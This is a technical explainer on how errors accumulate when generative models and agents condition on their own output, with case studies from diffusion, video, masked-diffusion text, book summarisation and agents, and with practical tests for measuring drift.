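The label is still $\epsilon$ alone. The extra noise stands in for the model's own errors, like the random pushes during a supervisor's demonstration, but the labels for those pushes showed how to recover and this one doesn't. Since the network can't distinguish the extra noise from the original, its best prediction is the total noise divided by $1+\gamma^2$, or about 99% of it. The network therefore learns to predict slightly less noise than is present, but it doesn't learn to correct any particular error.

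On four of five image collections, the perturbed models nevertheless did better with 80 steps than standard models did with 1,000. It is less clear that they did so by limiting accumulated errors. With a different sampling procedure, perturbation improved the FID by about 7 points in 10-step runs but by only 0.9 points in 1,000-step runs, where errors have more chances to build up.

With fewer steps, a model takes its own output as input fewer times, but each step is harder. On one collection, a standard model scored 2.99 with 1,000 steps, 2.95 with 300, and 3.37 with 100.

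### Video

Many video generators produce a clip in chunks. The model denoises each chunk while reading the chunks before it, so a slight excess of colour in one can become a larger excess in the next. In *Self Forcing*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on chunks it had generated itself. They also tested directly how the model is affected by reading its own output, by varying the number of times it did so while keeping the video the same length.

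Their base model compresses a five-second clip into 21 frames. It uses its earlier output as input six times per clip if it generates the frames in chunks of three, and 20 times if it generates them one at a time, not counting the denoising steps within a chunk. The table gives scores out of 100 on VBench, a standard test of video quality, for models trained with the same kind of loss and four denoising steps.

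| Earlier frames in training | 6 self-readings | 20 self-readings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 82.32 | 78.12 | −4.20 |
| Real, with added noise | 82.76 | 80.56 | −2.20 |
| The model's own | 84.31 | 84.26 | −0.05 |

If a single frame were harder to generate than a group of three, the third model should have got worse too, but it didn't. This is good evidence that the damage came from giving a model its own output as input without having trained it on that output.

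Self Forcing applies its loss to the whole video because it has no label for each frame. If a generated cat has turned left, the real clip in which it turned right no longer shows what should come next. In one version, a larger video model estimates how to change the generated clip to make it more like the larger model's own output, and a second network estimates how to make it more like what the trained model currently produces. The difference between the two estimates gives the direction of the update. Like on-policy distillation, this minimises a reverse KL divergence on the model's own output, but it compares entire clips instead of single tokens.

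With the fix, quality still declined in videos much longer than those in training. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) also notes that researchers have seen colour shifts and blurring even after removing the mismatch between training and use, so the mismatch can't be the only cause.

Po, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *BAgger*, adapted DAgger more literally. They argue that no person could feasibly draw the frames that would lead a degraded video back to a good one, so they have the model continue a real opening, let the video degrade, and play the result backwards. The reversed clip begins with degraded frames and ends with real ones, so it demonstrates a recovery. The prompt includes a phrase such as "in reverse" to account for the direction. The first four of the clip's seven chunks serve only as context, and the loss covers the last three.

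However, only the final chunk is real. The other two are the model's early output, so they are better than what came before but not correct. The method also relies on reversed videos looking plausible and on corrections learned from them carrying over to forward videos.

Each round added 27,000 reversed clips to 55,000 real ones. The researchers measured drift in 50-second videos as the image quality of the first fifth minus the average for the whole video. As in the corridor example, results got worse before they improved: drift was 7.3 before any corrections, 11.8 after one round, 5.9 after two and 3.6 after three. The original model had made colours too strong, and the first round made them too weak.

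After three rounds, the model scored 88 for motion and 59 for the quality of single frames. Self Forcing scored 74 and 65, and its long videos became nearly static. Its reverse KL loss may be part of the reason.

### Text with blanks

Some newer language models start with a text made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fill them in any order. At each step, the model predicts every blank at once and keeps some of the predictions. A model that completes a 256-token answer in 32 steps reads its own earlier output 31 times, compared with 255 times if it wrote the answer one token at a time from left to right.

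Reading its own output less often does not necessarily reduce a model's mistakes, because the model picks the tokens within each step independently of one another. In the earlier example, the texts are split evenly between "New York" and "Los Angeles". A model that fills both blanks in one step never reads its own output, but it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. With two steps, it can read its first word and choose the second to match. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) identifies this independence as a source of error, along with the inability to correct a wrong token once it is visible.

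During training, the model predicts words that have been hidden at random in a real text. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) points out that when the model is in use, the pattern of blanks is no longer random, because the model first fills the positions where it is most confident. The visible words may also be wrong, whereas in training they are always right.

The pattern of filled blanks is the easier problem. *Stop Training for the Worst* (2026) lets the model choose which blanks to fill, as it would in use, but fills them with the real words instead of the model's predictions. Because the text is always real, every label stays correct, and the model still never trains on a state that contains a mistake.

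*When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) explains that a diffusion language model trained only to fill blanks has no direct training in correcting wrong words, or in keeping right ones when there are errors nearby. The paper's method puts wrong tokens into real texts and trains the model to correct them. In use, the model then chooses in a single pass which blanks to fill and which visible tokens to change. *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (2026) also allows corrections, by turning some visible tokens back into blanks during generation.

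When a program replaces one word of a real text, the correct label is the word it removed. But random mistakes are a poor substitute for the model's own. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrote "Japan" where the text should mention France. "Japan" fits its surroundings so well that the model then gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.91. A random word such as "spoon" would be easy to spot and would mislead the model much less.

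Training on the model's own mistakes has the same flaw as scheduled sampling, because the original text can supply the wrong label after a mistake. Suppose the original sentence is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model has filled the first blank with "Japan". Using "Paris" as the label for the second blank teaches the model that Paris is the capital of Japan. Filling the second blank with "Tokyo" would make the sentence true, and so would using "Paris" and changing "Japan" back to "France". If the user asked about France, only changing "Japan" back is right. If the user asked for any fact about a capital city, either repair works, so the half-finished text has no single correct label.

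A model can also learn which predictions to keep at each step. *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?* (2026) compares two rules for labelling that choice, both based on a slower reference run whose final text is known. Suppose the reference run fills blanks A, B and C in that order, and the model currently predicts A and C correctly but B wrongly. The first rule keeps every prediction that matches the final text, so it keeps A and C. The second, stricter rule keeps only A, because filling C early would create a state that the reference run never reached and could change what the model predicts for B. The stricter rule rejects 28.7% of the tokens that the first rule keeps, so knowing the final text is not enough to determine the right next step.

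A model that follows either rule fills several blanks at once, so it visits only 34% of the states in the reference run under the strict rule and 25% under the permissive one. Training on labels for all the reference states would therefore mostly cover states that the model never visits.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a tree to summarise novels that were far too long for their language model to read at once. A program cuts a book into about 200 passages, and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book. A typical tree has four levels, so the top summary depends on three successive rounds in which the model summarises its own summaries.

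Summarizing a book in a tree limits how many summaries each fact passes through. Suppose every summary has a 2% chance of distorting a particular fact, and no later summary corrects it. If a fact from the first chapter passes through four summaries, it stays intact about 92% of the time. If the model instead kept one running summary and rewrote it after each of 200 passages, the same fact would stay intact less than 2% of the time.

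In the real tree, summaries at the same level are also connected, because the model reads earlier ones to make sense of later passages. A mistake about a character in the first passage could in principle pass through all 200 passage summaries before moving up the tree. But the model also reads the original text of each passage, which should limit how far such mistakes spread.

The training resembles DAgger. The best available model writes the lower summaries, and a person then writes the summary that should follow from them. The researchers keep the data from all earlier rounds. In later rounds, people mostly choose the better of two summaries by the model. Choosing is quicker than writing, but it gives a reward instead of a label. After each round, the improved model writes different lower summaries, so the higher levels again receive inputs they weren't trained on.

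Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, not against the whole book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to know this and reported a marriage proposal. The "correct" label at the next level up repeats the proposal, because a faithful summary of that input has to include it. Every label above the mistake can therefore be right for its own task while the summary of the book is wrong.

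Labelling against the book would expose the error, but people took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write the summary, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Such a label might not help anyway, because the word "dance" appears nowhere in the higher-level input, so the model would have to contradict its input with no sign that the input was wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest letting people consult the original text when the summaries are confusing, and the model would need the same access to learn from their corrections. Their model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which ruled this out.

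Full-book summaries received clearly lower ratings than the individual tasks, as we would expect if errors accumulate on the way up. Labels at the higher levels were also less reliable, since people agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. The researchers therefore began with the passages and moved up once those summaries were reasonable. Extra training on passages generally improved the summaries one level up, while training on the whole tree was no better than training on only its first branch. When the budget for labels is limited, most labels should go to the lowest level first, because every other summary depends on it.

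## Testing a trained model for drift

A model drifts if it makes more errors in the states it reaches on its own than in the supervisor's states at the same point in a run. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this, because they contain only the supervisor's states. In use, a model that scores 99% on them may average 1 mistake per 100 steps if it recovers from its mistakes, or 37 if it doesn't.

Arora and colleagues tested GPT-2 on texts of different lengths. Across those lengths, log perplexity on real text had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error rate on real text, which is almost true by definition, but only 0.40 with the error rate on GPT-2's own text. They compared only text lengths, so this doesn't show how well perplexity would rank two different models.

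The four tests below use fresh runs on tasks the model hasn't trained on. A developer should do them before relabelling and again afterwards.

### 1. Compare errors at the same step

The supervisor and the model each carry out the same tasks. At every step, the developer measures how often the model disagrees with the supervisor, both in the states the supervisor reached and in those the model reached. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* measured disagreement only in the states its coding agents reached. Measuring both matters because the tenth decision may be harder than the first regardless of who made the earlier ones.

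Runs that end early need to be handled separately. If a run stops when the van crashes, the worst runs are missing from the later steps, and the model looks better at those steps than it is.

Arora and colleagues give two summary measures. Let $\epsilon_{\le l}$ be the model's average loss per step over the first $l$ steps of the supervisor's runs. Let $R_{\le l}$ be its total loss over the first $l$ steps of its own runs, minus the supervisor's loss, which is normally zero. Then

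$$\text{AccErr}(l)=\frac{R_{\le l}}{\epsilon_{\le l}},\qquad \%\text{ExAccErr}(l)=100\times\frac{R_{\le l}-l\,\epsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\epsilon_{\le l}}.$$

Accumulated error (AccErr) equals $l$ if the model errs equally often in both kinds of state and can approach $l^2$ in the worst case. Excess accumulated error (%ExAccErr) is the percentage of additional loss in the model's own runs. Arora and colleagues use a loss based on the supervisor's token probabilities, but we can count mistakes instead when each state has one right action.

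Here is an invented task with five steps. The table shows mistakes per 100 runs.

| Model and states | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned, supervisor's states | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Cloned, own states | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Relabelled, supervisor's states | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Relabelled, own states | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

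For the cloned model, $\epsilon_{\le5}$ is 0.02 and $R_{\le5}$ is 0.20, so the accumulated error is 10 and the excess is 100%. For the relabelled model, the figures are 0.024 and 0.14, which give an accumulated error of 5.8 and an excess of 17%. The cloned model would score better on held-out demonstrations, but the relabelled one makes 30% fewer mistakes in use.

The excess can also fall because the model makes more mistakes in the supervisor's states. If relabelling had doubled the cloned model's mistakes there and left its own runs unchanged, the excess would be zero even though the model had not improved. Reports should therefore give the total $R$ next to the percentage. They should also give task success, because a car that has crashed may match its supervisor's actions at every step after the crash.

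### 2. Plot errors against step number

The share of runs without an error falls over time even if errors don't compound. At a constant 1% error rate per step, 13% of runs are free of errors after 200 steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* therefore plots the hazard, the probability of an error at a given step among runs with none so far. The hazard is a flat line if the error rate is constant.

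A rising hazard suggests that later steps are harder or that the growing length of the input is causing errors. It isn't evidence of compounding, because it covers only runs with no earlier error. To see what earlier errors do, the developer should also plot the error rate at each step over all runs. If that rate rises above the hazard, the runs that have already gone wrong are making more mistakes than the others. Part of the gap may still come from difficult tasks, which cause errors both early and late.

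The scoring rule has to evaluate each step relative to the model's state before that step, including any earlier errors. Suppose a model keeping a running total is off by 10 at one step and then adds every later number correctly. A program that compares its answers with the correct totals would mark every later step wrong, and the plot would show severe drift even though the model made only one mistake.

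Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, studied more than 50 language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each task had a long answer with exactly one right value at each position. Accuracy fell later in the answers, and when 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Their scoring compares answers position by position, so one skipped item can make everything after it count as wrong. Such a decline can suggest drift, but establishing its cause requires an experiment.

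### 3. Insert a known mistake

The developer stops a correct run at some step and inserts one mistake. The model then continues several times from the changed state and several times from the unchanged one. Both sets of runs start at the same step of the same task, so a difference in later errors comes from the inserted mistake. The developer should record whether the model corrects the mistake, whether it makes new ones and whether it finishes the task.

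This test can find a weakness that ordinary runs never expose. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the small model Qwen3-8B numbered a series of records without a counting error in 8,000 steps. The researcher then raised the count by 10 at about step 100 in each of 20 runs. The model had no tendency to check its count, and it kept counting from the wrong number in all 20. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

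Amit and colleagues tested the effect of errors separately from the effect of length. The model had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, so a wrong letter didn't change the right answer for the next one. The researchers corrupted some of the earlier letters or corrected wrong ones, then had the model write the next letter again. Adding errors lowered accuracy more than removing them raised it. The accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the accuracy of the last ten letters. Length also lowered accuracy on its own, but 95% of that drop had occurred by about the 67th letter.

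A model can reach the right final answer without noticing a mistake in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step of a model's written reasoning on questions it had answered correctly. The model corrected the step in 27% of cases and reached a wrong answer in 28%. In the other 45%, it got the right answer without correcting the step, which had therefore probably not mattered much. These shares depend on the grading method, and simple text-matching rules had put the share of wrong answers at 43%.

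With an agent, the mistake has to be in the files or database as well as in the history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents after they had saved a wrong value, then changed only the history. With a truthful note about the error, agents got 66% of the remaining items right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, even though the agent could now read the right value there. A developer who edits only the history is therefore also testing how the model copes with a history that doesn't match the saved data.

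### 4. Label a sample of late states

Labelling every step is practical when the supervisor is a program. If it is a person, the developer can draw one state at random from the last third of each run, mix these with equally late states from the supervisor's own runs, and have the person label the mixture without knowing which are which. One state from each of ten runs is better than ten states from one run, because neighbouring states often repeat the same mistake. Leaving out successful runs would exaggerate the drift.

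This test detects only large effects. With 200 states and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% needs about 2,200 states of each kind.

The supervisor should also take over at some of the late states and try to finish the run. If the supervisor usually fails too, the useful labels are earlier in the run.

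### Was it the states or the number of labels?

A model that improves after relabelling has usually also received more labels, which could explain the improvement. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* has the clearest control for this. It trained models on equal numbers of labels and tested them on 511 simulated scenes. Its retrieval robot, TRACE, pushes objects aside to reach a target while its own arm blocks the camera's view. TRACE's supervisor is a program with access to every object's position.

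| Labels | Supervisor's states | Model's own states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | 66.7% | 87.8% | 21.1 points |
| 111,555 | 78.8% | 90.7% | 11.9 points |

The bottom right figure is for DAgger after three rounds, so its data include the original demonstrations. Every model had 10,000 training updates, and each result is an average over three training runs. The 95% confidence intervals for the differences are 18.3 to 23.9 points and 9.5 to 14.4 points.

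Comparing the cloned model's 66.7% with DAgger's 90.7% mixes two changes, because DAgger had four times as many labels and many of them covered different states. The number of labels is the same within each row of the table, so it can't explain the difference there. In the column for the supervisor's states, only the number of labels changes, and its effect was 12.1 points. The model trained on 26,373 labels for model states beat the one trained on 111,555 demonstration labels by nine points.

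The supervisor itself succeeded in 96.7% of scenes, so DAgger closed 24 of the 30 percentage points between the clone and its supervisor. The experiment doesn't show that the labelled states had to come from the model's own runs. Random pushes during the demonstrations would also have added variety, and a third group trained on such data would have tested whether that variety was enough. The groups were also matched on training data but not on the total amount of labelling, because a model needs some training before it can visit useful states.

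### Errors in the model's own history

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues is a version of the inserted-mistake test that varies the whole history. As a control, they used an error-free history, so that any drop in accuracy between the first turn and turn 100 came from length alone. Accuracy dropped further when they added wrong answers to the history, an effect of past errors that they call self-conditioning.

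Even models with more than 200 billion parameters showed this effect when they answered without written reasoning, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Written reasoning had removed the effect in Qwen3 models, and telling models to recheck their total at each turn was less reliable. Rechecking helped one family, Gemma 3, in the early turns, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy later collapsed.

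Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a shopping test and 48% on ALFWorld's household tasks. These estimates are rough because the notes describe agents repeating mistakes, but nobody ran the same agents with a clean history for comparison.

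Newer work shows that models can complete long chains of dependent steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that computes MD5, a checksum that one wrong bit would ruin, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The model repeats the basic operations and uses the most common result, which makes the process reliable by reducing the number of errors rather than by recovering from them.

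Recovery is still poor in a recent test with realistic mistakes. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. Such an error is hard to notice because the tool reports success. Twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, then continued from the states these errors had left. To recover fully, a model had to fix the error, damage nothing else and finish the task. In tasks with a live user, it also had to tell the user about the error. The best model recovered fully in 16% of cases without help and 27% with instructions for the repair. No model could have scored 100%, since 15 of the errors were provably impossible to fix.

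The models had trouble repairing errors as well as noticing them. In one group of tasks, telling them that they had made an error, or even which action was wrong, changed almost nothing. Telling them how to repair the error raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70 in 228 runs, which supports training on labels that demonstrate repairs. However, most of the models were continuing another model's run, so developers measuring drift should use errors made by the model they are testing.

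### False readings

**Harder late steps can look like drift.** In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the model had to recognise records it had already seen. Its error rate on this task rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. But records from 150 or 300 steps back could reappear only late in a run. Repeats from 5 or 40 steps back occurred both early and late, and the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. Part of the rise was real, since the model wrongly reported a new record as a repeat once in 3,860 steps before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 steps after it. Even that may reflect the growing list of records to remember. Comparing late steps with early ones of the same difficulty would have avoided much of the confusion.

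**A success score may not show whether the agent fixed its error.** Dokme and colleagues found that 40 of 84 successful runs in one set of tasks left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Agents can also fix every error and still fail the task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error and in 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. A developer should therefore score the repair separately, at the end of the run, because agents sometimes undo a correction. In 57 runs, open models had corrected an error with the help of repair instructions, and in 10 of these they later undid the correction.

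**Supervisors can disagree with themselves.** Suppose a supervisor labels 100 early states and 100 late states twice, changing 4 of the early labels and 15 of the late ones. If the model disagrees with the supervisor in 6% of early states and 17% of late ones, its error rate seems to have almost tripled, but the supervisor's inconsistency could account for the whole increase. Labelling some states twice, several days apart, reveals this inconsistency. Where several actions are acceptable, the supervisor can instead judge whether the model's action was a mistake. Dokme and colleagues similarly reviewed doubtful cases individually, because an action that differs from the reference solution may be equally valid.
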